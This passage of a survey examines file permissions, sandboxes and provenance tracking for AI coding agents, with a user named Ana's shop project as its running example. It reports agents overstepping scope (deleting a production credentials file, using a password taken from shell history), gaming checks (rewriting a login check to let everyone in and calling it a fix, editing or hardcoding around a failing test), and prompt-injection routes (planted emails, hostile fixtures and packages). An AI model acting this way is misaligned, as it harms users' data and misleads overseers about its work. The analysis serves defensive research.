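| System | What it checks before the compiler starts | What limits the compiler's own file access |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Whether the agent holds an Exec grant for the command | A separate sandbox, if there is one |
| ELBA | The file library has no function that starts another program | Nothing in the library, if a developer adds such a function |
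| TACIT | Whether the command is on an allowlist | A separate sandbox, if there is one |
| PORTICO | Which files and effects the command appears to involve; unknown commands need approval or fail | A separate sandbox, if there is one |
| AgentCap | Whether the agent holds a valid token for the tool | A separate sandbox, if there is one |

AgentCap's limit on calls doesn't help much here, because one permitted call to a build tool can open thousands of files. PORTICO checks the command more closely, but with the same limits as any other command filter. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once an outside program starts, TACIT guarantees no more than the allowlist does, and they recommend using a sandbox as well.

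In the runner and patcher example, the fixture that printed the false message is code that `pytest` runs. Without a sandbox, the fixture could write the attacker's key to `src/auth/keys.py` directly, whatever grants the runner held and whether or not the model believed the message. CapScope stops the attack only when the attacker has to persuade the model.

An ordinary project sandbox wouldn't be enough either, since it would let the tests write anywhere in the project. The harness would need to build a separate sandbox for each agent, based on that agent's grants, so that the runner's commands could read `src` but not change it. Bubblewrap or Landlock could enforce this limit because CapScope already records its file grants as places in the directory tree. The runner would need somewhere to write test output, and a compiler would need somewhere to write the programs it builds.

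None of the five evaluations tests that combination. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution and found that researchers almost never compare sandboxes and capability systems on a shared benchmark. It is therefore unclear how much protection each would add to the other.

### Results on the six cases

Suppose Ana's agent in CapScope has Read and Write grants for only `app.py`, `config` and `old`, a narrower set than in the published tests. In ELBA, the agent's code receives `Path` values for the same three. In TACIT, the agent may use the whole project, but Ana has marked `secrets.env` as classified. The first five rows cover the systems' own file functions. All the results follow from the systems' designs, not from tests. PORTICO and AgentCap don't appear because how they treat files depends on how a developer connects the tools.

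| Case | CapScope | ELBA | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct: the real path is outside every grant | Correct: `//` refuses the link | Correct if the library resolves links before it checks the directory |
| Hard link | Wrong: the grant for `old` covers `old/env.bak` | Wrong: the `Path` for `old` leads to it | Wrong: `old/env.bak` isn't marked as classified |
| Rename | Correct for `notes.txt` at the top of the project; wrong if Ana moves it into `config` | Same as CapScope | Wrong: `notes.txt` isn't marked as classified |
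| Replacement on save | Correct: no grant covers either file | Correct: no `Path` leads to either file | Partly correct: the new `secrets.env` is classified, but the temporary file isn't |
| Second mount | Partly correct: the keys are closed at `/workspace`, but so is `app.py` | Correct: the code can't use an absolute path to either place | Wrong if the library opens `/workspace`, unless Ana marks the keys there too |
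| Outside build files | Partly correct: the build finishes, but no grant limits what it writes | Wrong: the agent can't start the build | Partly correct, as in CapScope |

TACIT does worst at protecting the keys because Ana has opened the whole project to the agent and excluded only one path. As with SELinux, putting the keys in a separate directory would also protect her editor's temporary file, but the agent could still read the keys unwrapped through the hard link in `old`.

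## Permissions that change while a coding task runs

Landlock, Capsicum and CapScope all protected Ana's keys by limiting the agent to a short list of files. She can write such a list for an edit to `config/client.json`, but she would have to guess for a build, because the programs in a build determine which files they need only as they run.

### The files one installation needs

Suppose Ana asks the agent to add a library that resizes product photos and then run the shop's tests. The agent uses `pip`, Python's package installer, which puts the library in `.venv`, a directory inside the project. On a typical Linux machine, the job uses these files:

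| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Start Python | `.venv/bin/python`, a link to `/usr/bin/python3`, and the standard library in `/usr/lib` | Nothing |
| Look up settings | `~/.config/pip/pip.conf` and possibly `~/.netrc` | Nothing |
| Download packages | `~/.cache/pip` | `~/.cache/pip` and `/tmp` |
| Compile any C code | The compiler, and header files in `/usr/include` | `/tmp` |
| Install the library | The finished package | `.venv/lib` |
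| Run the tests | `app.py`, the new library and the test data | `__pycache__`, `/tmp` and perhaps a database |

Pip compiles C code only when it can't find a prebuilt package for Ana's processor and Python version, so the same command may need a compiler on her laptop but not on a colleague's. The library she installs may depend on other libraries, and a new release of any of them can change which files the installation reads. When pip builds a package from source, it can run the publisher's code, which may try to open any file. The build generates code that the tests must load but that didn't exist when Ana wrote her rules.

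The file `~/.netrc` is harder to deal with than a cache. It stores logins for servers, and pip checks it if Ana's company keeps its packages on a private server. It may also hold logins that have nothing to do with the shop, and a file rule can't allow access to just one line.

A task that takes several commands can lose its temporary files between them. On Linux, Zed gives sandboxed commands a fresh `/tmp` and clears it between tool calls. If one command unpacks an archive there, the unpacked files are gone when the next tool call runs. Tests may also need a socket to reach a local database, which Zed users can allow only by turning the sandbox off.

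Git can attach a second working directory, called a worktree, to an existing repository, so that an agent can work on a fix while Ana keeps editing in `shop`. If the agent's worktree is `/home/ana/shop-fix`, the project's history is still in `/home/ana/shop/.git`, and the agent has to write to that location as well when it commits. Zed's ban on writing to `.git` also applies there, so its agent can't commit from the worktree while sandboxed.

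### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when permissions don't fit the work, using 290 reports from 2024 to 2026 that cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. They left out cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive action the user had asked for. When several reports described the same event, they kept only the earliest.

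They labelled 158 reports as incidents with confirmed damage, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Of the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding those that lacked the relevant detail, 42% involved harm outside the project: 16% to system files, 13% to home directories and 13% to secrets. In one case, an agent copied empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then removed the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

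The other 58% happened inside the project, where Codex, OpenCode and Cursor generally let an agent write without asking. A tighter boundary around the project wouldn't have prevented that harm. Among reports that covered recovery, 23% described permanent loss and another 17% partial loss, such as work that the user hadn't committed to Git.

The study also sorted all 290 reports by cause. Besides the failures of command filters described earlier, three groups concern permissions that didn't suit the task:

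| Cause | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid policy | 130 | No policy covered the operation, or the policy was too loose or too strict |
| Sandbox misfit | 41 | The harness had no sandbox, or the sandbox didn't hold |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user had chosen a setting that skipped the prompt |

Loose rules did harm, but so did strict ones, because users turned them off. Gemini CLI blocked all access outside the project, so its agents couldn't install dependencies, and some users disabled its protection altogether. Other users turned off sandboxes that stopped their test suite or kept a program from using the graphics processor.

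These numbers don't show how often such incidents happen, because the collection includes only sessions in which something went wrong. It contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but it doesn't record how many people used each product or how readily they complain on GitHub. Automatic approval may appear in 80 reports because it is dangerous, because it is popular, or both. The finding that 83% of users noticed the damage at once is partly a result of the method, since people who never notice damage can't report it.

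### How carefully people answer prompts

A prompt can fill a gap in Ana's list if she reads the prompt. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where the company argues for replacing most prompts with an automated classifier.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can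 run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

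The paid testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so Ana might be more careful on her own machine. The low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions, though paid testers may also hurry to finish. The result seems good enough to show that a prompt late in a long task protects her much less than one at the start.

Sandboxing can reduce permission prompts, because the harness can let a command run without asking inside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company called this reduction safe, but it did not publish a measurement of safety with the figure or explain how it counted prompts. The remaining prompts should mostly concern access outside the sandbox, where it is hardest to judge what a build needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing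 safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

### Ways to give a running task more access

When `pip` needs a directory that Ana didn't list, the harness can respond in several ways:

| Method | What Ana decides | What happens to the installation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the command | Whether `pip install` may run | It waits to start |
| Ask about the path | Whether programs may use `~/.cache/pip` | It waits at that file, or before it starts |
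| Rerun outside the sandbox | Whether the command may run without the sandbox's limits | It fails and starts again |
| Restart with a wider policy | Which paths to add | It fails and starts again |
| Stage the changes | Whether to keep the result | It finishes first |

Asking before a command runs lets the user stop it before it does harm, but the command's text may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The permission prompt showed a script with error handling and a final check, and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`. Choosing that option would have allowed every later in-place edit with `sed -i`. A rule allowing only that exact script would have been nearly useless, because the model was unlikely to write it the same way again.

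Ana can reuse a decision about a path more easily, because the decision applies whichever program opens the file. Zed prompts the user about paths outside its default limits before a command starts, and the user can approve them for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed's agent must give a reason for the request, which helps against honest mistakes, but a model under prompt injection can give a false reason.

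Zhong and colleagues found that when a sandboxed command fails, Codex and Cursor both offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. This removes far more protection than the task requires. If `pip` failed only because it couldn't write to `~/.cache/pip`, Ana's approval would also let the rerun read her SSH keys and change files throughout her home directory. A hostile package could trigger that prompt by making the command fail.

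Restarting with a wider policy keeps the other limits in place. It is the usual choice with Landlock, whose rules can only tighten, and with bubblewrap, whose view of the filesystem stays fixed while a command runs. After a restart, pip can reuse packages it has already downloaded, but a long build may lose more work. Ana also has to find out which path was missing, and many programs print only "Permission denied". Under a fixed ceiling like CapScope's, an omission can even end the whole task.

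NVIDIA recommends that an organisation first ban access to critical files outside the workspace, with no user able to override the ban. The agent could then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and use a few listed resources, such as one SSH key. Anything else would need approval case by case. Actions that break the sandbox's isolation would need approval every time, because NVIDIA considers a single approval for repeated use inadequate.

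Requiring approval every time makes sense for a rare action such as using an SSH key. It works badly for a package cache, because Ana would get a prompt for each installation and soon stop reading them. A lasting permission for `~/.cache/pip` seems safer in practice, as long as programs outside the sandbox don't run code from it without checking it first.

### YoloFS: questions, staging and snapshots

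Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that asks about paths and stages changes, which means holding them in a separate place until the user accepts them. YoloFS sits on top of the computer's ordinary file system and handles every file request made through it. In simplified notation, Ana's rules could be:

```
/                              ask
/usr                           read-only
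/home/ana/shop                 allow
/home/ana/shop/secrets.env     hidden
```

A hidden file is missing from directory listings, and any attempt to open it fails as if it didn't exist. A fifth setting, deny, blocks access but leaves the name visible. The nearest rule above a file applies, so Ana can grant access to the project and still exclude her keys. Landlock doesn't allow this kind of exception.

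Suppose the agent now installs the photo library, and the library's setup script does more than it should:

1. Pip tries to open a file in `~/.cache/pip`. The nearest rule is `ask`, so the kernel pauses that part of pip and sends the path, the operation and the program's name to a helper program, which asks Ana.
2. Ana allows the access and attaches the new rule to the whole of `~/.cache/pip`. Pip continues from the point where it stopped, and later files in that directory produce no questions.
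3. The setup script opens `config/client.json` for writing. YoloFS copies the file into a private store and directs the write to the copy, leaving the original alone.
4. The script deletes `README.md`. YoloFS records the deletion, and the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk.
5. When the command ends, the agent receives a summary of the changed files. It can accept them or return to an earlier snapshot.
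6. Ana reviews whatever the agent has kept. She can commit the changes, which repeats them on the real file system, or discard them.

YoloFS stores file contents separately from the directory structure. A rename therefore changes only the record of where a path leads, whereas OverlayFS would copy the file. To preserve old versions, YoloFS increments a counter at every snapshot and marks each staged file with the counter's value. If the agent writes to a file marked with an older value, YoloFS writes to a new copy and keeps the old one.

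Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase what came after it, so Ana can still inspect the abandoned attempt, and the agent can go back to it if returning was a mistake. YoloFS also treats Git's commands as ordinary file operations, so it can restore uncommitted work that `git reset --hard` has discarded.

Staging also helps with the Git hooks that an agent can plant for Ana to run later. A hook stays in the staged copy until she commits it to the disk, so Git doesn't run it when she works outside YoloFS. She still has to notice it in the review. A dependency can add thousands of files, and if she skips through them at the end of a task, she may approve the hook without seeing it, much as she might approve a prompt without reading it.

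Staging can't undo a read. Once the agent has read a secret, discarding its changes doesn't remove the secret from the model's conversation or from a server that has received it, so YoloFS has to ask before the read. Each answer becomes a rule for a path, and the rule applies to every program. If Ana allows reads of `~/.netrc` so that pip can use it, a hostile test that runs later can read it too unless she removes the rule first. Staging also can't recall a network message or undo a change in a database that runs outside YoloFS.

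YoloFS attaches its rules to a mount, rather than to a process as Landlock does, according to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*. The rules therefore don't apply to a process that reaches the disk by another route. The researchers connected YoloFS to Claude Code through a hook on the shell tool, so Claude Code's built-in file tools would presumably bypass YoloFS unless Ana ran the whole harness inside it.

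### Tests with hidden damage

To find out whether agents would use this information, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does unexpected damage. For example, a formatter deletes documentation, or a packaging command deletes the source code. In some tasks the harmful code is visible in a short script, and in others it is hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program. The researchers didn't tell the agents to look for it.

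| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8; accepted it in 3, where it remained staged |
| Claude Code | Caused damage in 10; asked the user first in 1 |
| Codex | Asked in all 11 to run the command outside its sandbox |
| Copilot | Caused damage in 10; asked the user first in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Caused damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |

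The three accepted changes looked like part of the job. In one, a dependency installer reset `config.json` and `.env` to production defaults, and the model classified this as normal for an installation, so Ana would have to catch the reset herself.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines, so a deleted file stood out. A summary of a large installation would be much harder to check. The test also gave the agent both a list of changes and a way to reverse them. Some agents might have used Git to repair the damage from the list alone, so the result doesn't isolate the value of snapshots.

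A second test measured how often agents interrupted the user. It contained 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. The test program approved every permission request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
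| Interruptions per task, inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Through a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, mainly because it let the agent change project files without asking. Outside the project, the difference was small. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely, but it averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 with YoloFS, because it often ran a command in the sandbox and then again outside it. The comparison had no separate entry for Claude Code with its opt-in sandbox, which also avoids prompts inside the project.

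Single operations don't have the unpredictable needs of an installation, so this test doesn't show how many questions a real build would produce. The researchers also repeatedly built the Linux kernel on YoloFS, but they did so to measure speed. The builds took about as long as on an ordinary file system, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Results on the six cases

Zhong and colleagues describe how YoloFS chooses between rules on nested directories, but not how renames or hard links affect those rules. The results below follow from the design, except the one for the symbolic link, which the 112 tasks covered. The results apply to Ana's rules from the example, with the agent's commands running in YoloFS and her editor running outside it.

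| Case | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct | YoloFS asks about the shared file and stages any write to it |
| Hard link | Wrong | `old/env.bak` comes under the project's `allow` rule |
| Rename | Correct for a rename by the agent, wrong for one by Ana | The agent can't find the hidden file to rename it, but no rule hides `notes.txt` |
| Replacement on save | Partly correct | The rule for `secrets.env` hides the new file, but the temporary file needs its own rule |
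| Second mount | Partly correct | No rule names `/workspace`, so Ana gets a question instead of a silent read |
| Outside build files | Correct | The build pauses, Ana opens the cache directory and the build continues |

The hard-link result is the least certain. To save time, YoloFS stores its latest access decision with the inode in memory. If both names share that stored decision, access to `old/env.bak` could depend on which name a program tried first.

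## Actions that are permitted but not intended

The rules described so far determine whether an agent may perform an operation on a thing, such as writing to `config` or running `pytest`. A user's request also implies why the agent should act, how far it should go and whose suggestions it should follow. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still do something Ana didn't want. Rashidi lists this gap between permission and intent as one of four root causes that recur across the research on agents' execution.

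### One edit in two situations

Suppose one of the shop's tests fails, and Ana asks the agent to make it pass. The test expects an item that costs 100 before tax to cost 119 with tax, but the function in `app.py` returns 120. The agent changes one line of `tests/test_tax.py`:

```
- assert price_with_tax(100) == 119
+ assert price_with_tax(100) == 120
```

If the tax rate has just risen from 19% to 20% and Ana updated only `app.py`, the edit fixes a bug in the test. If the rate is still 19%, the bug is in `app.py`, and the edit stops the test from catching it, so the shop overcharges its customers.

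Both writes go to the same path and inode, with the same label, and could use the same handle. They also contain the same characters, so a rule about a tool's arguments can't distinguish them either.

An access rule is a function P(r) of a request r, which consists of the agent, the operation, the object and any arguments. Whether Ana wants the action also depends on circumstances s outside the request, such as the current tax rate. P(r) is the same whenever r is the same, so if Ana wants the action in one situation but not in another with the same r, the rule is wrong in one of them. Adding information to r helps only if it includes the part of s that affects whether she wants the action.

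### A benchmark of unrequested actions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than the user asked when no attacker is involved. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios and was run across four products and six models, for about 7,500 runs in total. In the paper's example scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a production system, and three of the four products deleted it.

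Qu and colleagues count an action as out of scope if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a place they list as sensitive, such as the shell history. Before each run, they decided what the request covered and wrote "traps", which are tests for particular actions outside that scope. One trap checks whether the agent deleted `.env.old`.

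During a run, the benchmark logs shell commands, collects the product's own record of its tool calls, and compares the files before and after. A fixed program, with no language model involved, checks this evidence and counts the whole run as out of scope if any trap was triggered. The benchmark includes a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap, and if a scripted careful agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one.

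Two people then reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the program had flagged. They upheld 19 of the flags and added none. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, although the six false alarms all came from one category of scenario with a faulty trap. The traps also catch only the kinds of overreach that their designers foresaw.

Rashidi highlights a rise in Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. It comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt. One version states what the user consents to, and the other leaves that statement out. Claude Code ran both versions with three models:

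| Model | Out of scope, with the statement | Out of scope, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given such a statement stops inferring limits from the task and only checks its actions against the text. They may be right, but an agent that obeys a written limit is also doing what its user wants.

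The size of the effect is uncertain. In the set of 500 scenarios, where four other features also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios without a stated limit and 11.8% of those with one. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Even in the small set, a repeat of the MiniMax test without a stated limit gave a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The 11.8% shows that writing a limit into the prompt doesn't enforce it. In one run with an explicit limit, an agent deleted a README marked "do not delete".

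The rate also differed between products. With Sonnet 4.6, it was 27.7% in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its design, which they describe as asking the user before continuing. But they switched off confirmation prompts in all four products and gave Codex full access to the disk, so the comparison doesn't test prompts or sandboxes. Differences in the products' instructions and tools may explain the gap.

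Ordinary permissions could have prevented some of the unrequested actions. In one run, the user asked the agent to deploy a service, and the agent searched the shell history for a database password and used it. A rule that denies the agent access to the shell history would have prevented this.

In another run, a test was failing with the error "unauthorized", and the user asked the agent to make it pass. The agent rewrote the login check in `auth.py` to let everyone in, and left a comment where the check should have been. According to the agent, the old function had refused everyone, so a proper repair would have changed the same function. File permissions therefore could not have allowed the proper repair while blocking the agent's change.

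### Policies written for one task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that also considers the user's request when deciding whether to permit an action. For each new task, a separate model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developers trust. In the prototype, this context includes the date, the user's email addresses and the names of files and directories, but not the contents of files or emails. The model then writes a policy for that task alone, specifying which tools the agent may use, patterns that their arguments must match and a reason for each rule. Ordinary code checks every action the agent proposes against this policy. If the code refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

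This resembles how Progent drafts its first policy, but the written reasons let a person compare each rule with its purpose. They also show how much of a request's meaning the rules can miss. In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent emails from work. The resulting policy lets it send email only from Alice to work addresses, and only if the subject contains "urgent". It would allow a reply with the subject "This isn't urgent" and block one with the subject "Server down".

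Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and averaged five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked an inappropriate forwarding request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column refers to a planted email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. A fixed rule about forwarding can't distinguish that task from the others. The evidence is slight, because it rests on one planted message and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

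Conseca also refused some harmless steps. For example, it stopped the agent from creating an empty summary file before filling it, because the task didn't strictly require that step. Conseca checks each action separately, so a policy that allows one email also allows any number of them.

Its protection depends on the quality of the policy, as Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the model writing the policy is safe. Even a safe model may lack the information it needs. For Ana's failing test, it would have her request and the project's file names, but not the tax rate. A policy that allowed edits to `tests` would let the agent hide the bug, while one that blocked them would prevent it from repairing an out-of-date test. Giving the policy model more to read would help it choose, but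 would also give attackers more ways to influence the policy.

### Tracking whose suggestion the agent follows

The agent might take the figure 120 from a stranger's comment on a public bug report. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of such origins. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
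2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model reads the text and returns an answer. The second model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags values with their sources and with who may read them. At each tool call, policy functions check these tags.

CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, which adds yet another meaning to the word. They describe data and don't open any file.

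Separating the two models prevents a hostile email from adding a tool call to the plan, but the email can still change what a planned call sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the plan is to read Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, then send the attacker a reply. Instructions in the email can make the second model copy the notes into the reply. CaMeL prevents this by tagging the notes as data the attacker may not read.

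The tags also have to account for choices the program makes based on a secret. If a program sends "yes" or "no" depending on a secret, the recipient learns something about the secret even though neither word was copied from it.

CaMeL's plan is a bad fit for debugging, where the agent must read an error message before it knows what to do next. The plan can contain conditions and loops, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the two-model design has no solution for tasks in which untrusted data specifies the actions. "Follow the steps in this bug report" is one such task.

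*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Injections got through when the checks were off. Several systems of this kind face a difficult case in which a user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document, and an attacker has written the payment details. Because the user asked the agent to follow the document, knowing that the details came from an outsider doesn't settle whether to pay.

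Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that CaMeL blocks useful work because it treats a tool call as a whole. That criticism seems too strong, because CaMeL tags individual values and its policies are Python functions, which could presumably test one argument at a time. But Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, makes the distinction explicit by giving each argument a role, such as a target (a recipient, web address or file path), a command or content. If a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page, PACT lets the page supply the body of the message but not the recipient.

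PACT stores three things with each value: the set of its origins O, a trust level τ and a set B of unresolved obligations, which are conditions still to be met. When the agent combines two values, the result carries

(O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

Untrusted text therefore stays untrusted after passing through a summary or another tool. Before each call, PACT compares every argument's trust level and origins with what its role requires, and checks that no obligation is unresolved. In a controlled test, removing the tracking between steps reduced the share of attacks that PACT stopped from 100% to 80%.

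PACT made no mistakes in 17 scenarios where it was given the correct roles and origins. On AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 injection tasks, it had to infer both. Using GPT-4o-mini, it completed 45 ordinary tasks and stopped all the injections. CaMeL also stopped them all but completed only 30 ordinary tasks. An agent with no defence completed 58, and only three of the 27 injections succeeded. PACT therefore completed 13 fewer tasks than the undefended agent and stopped three more attacks. That can be worthwhile if one attack could do serious harm, but these tests are a weak check of the defence because so few attacks succeed without it.

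Inferring the labels is the weak point. On 20 real Model Context Protocol tools, PACT assigned the right role in 87.1% of cases and the right origin in 77.4%. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, an agent declares its purpose, but that declaration can't replace such labels because the model itself supplies it.

If Ana names `tests/test_tax.py` in her request and a stranger's comment supplies the 120, PACT would probably allow the edit, because the path comes from her and the new text counts as content. Fan and colleagues say that PACT doesn't cover harmful content in a permitted field. This gap is larger for code than for email, because the text of a source file determines what the program will do. Requiring a trusted origin for all new code would close the gap, but then the agent couldn't use anything it had read in documentation or a bug report.

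A rule about origins also helps little when nobody is attacking. In the tidying scenario, the agent finds both `scratch.tmp` and `.env.old` by listing the user's own directory. The two names have the same origin, so the rule allows either both deletions or neither.

### Asking the user

Ana knows the tax rate or can look it up, so she can decide whether the test or the code is right if the harness asks her. A prompt such as "Edit `tests/test_tax.py`?" leaves that question out. Showing the changed line is better, because she can see 119 become 120. It would be more useful to tell her that the test and the code use different tax rates and ask which is right.

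The agent would first have to recognise that there is a question. An agent that has misread the request will probably describe its edit as routine. In the login example, the agent's closing summary presented the missing check as a fix. The harness can replace a link's misleading name with the real path, but it can't correct a misleading description of an edit because it, too, lacks information about the edit's purpose.

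Few of Anthropic's testers refused even a clearly dangerous command, and Ana's one-line edit looks harmless. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This may be because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Asking about the purpose once, before the work begins, might therefore work better. Conseca lets developers show users the whole policy and its reasons at that point. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect this kind of policy to cause less fatigue than ordinary confirmations, but they didn't test it on users. Rashidi cites a review that found little academic research on the approval prompts and permission settings that companies ship.

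Other ways of involving the user also don't guarantee that a permitted action is one the user intended. When Ana drags a file into the conversation, she shows which file she means but not what she wants done to it. Staging lets her see the finished change before it reaches the disk, but she still has to notice one altered number.

### How far finer permissions help

Finer permissions can prevent many unrequested actions. In the tidying scenario, `.env.old` survives if the agent may delete only `scratch.tmp` and the other rubbish file. But whoever writes that permission must already know which files are rubbish, which is what the user wanted the agent to decide. The more exactly a rule describes the right result, the more of the task its author has already done. Ana could write a precise rule for the payment timeout because she knew the old and new values, but she would have to find the bug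 before she could write one for the tax test.

Permissions can't recognise intent, but they still limit the damage when an agent misreads a request. CapScope, for example, blocked most of the injected actions that its model requested, without judging whether any text was hostile. Bouras and colleagues write that their system "does not make every covered effect safe". If Ana's agent misreads her request about the tax test, a narrow grant may not protect the test, but it can stop the mistake from affecting her payment keys and her other projects.

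Ana can also set the limit where a wrong refusal does little harm. For example, when she asks the agent to make a failing test pass, the harness can let it write to `app.py` but not to `tests`. The agent then can't hide a bug in the code by changing the test, a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed for months. If the test is out of date, the agent has to ask her, which takes a minute. The harness can apply this rule without determining whether the test or the code is wrong.

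Even then, the agent could add a line to `app.py` that returns 119 whenever the price is exactly 100. The test would pass, but the shop would overcharge for everything else. The agent would have changed only the file that Ana allowed it to edit.
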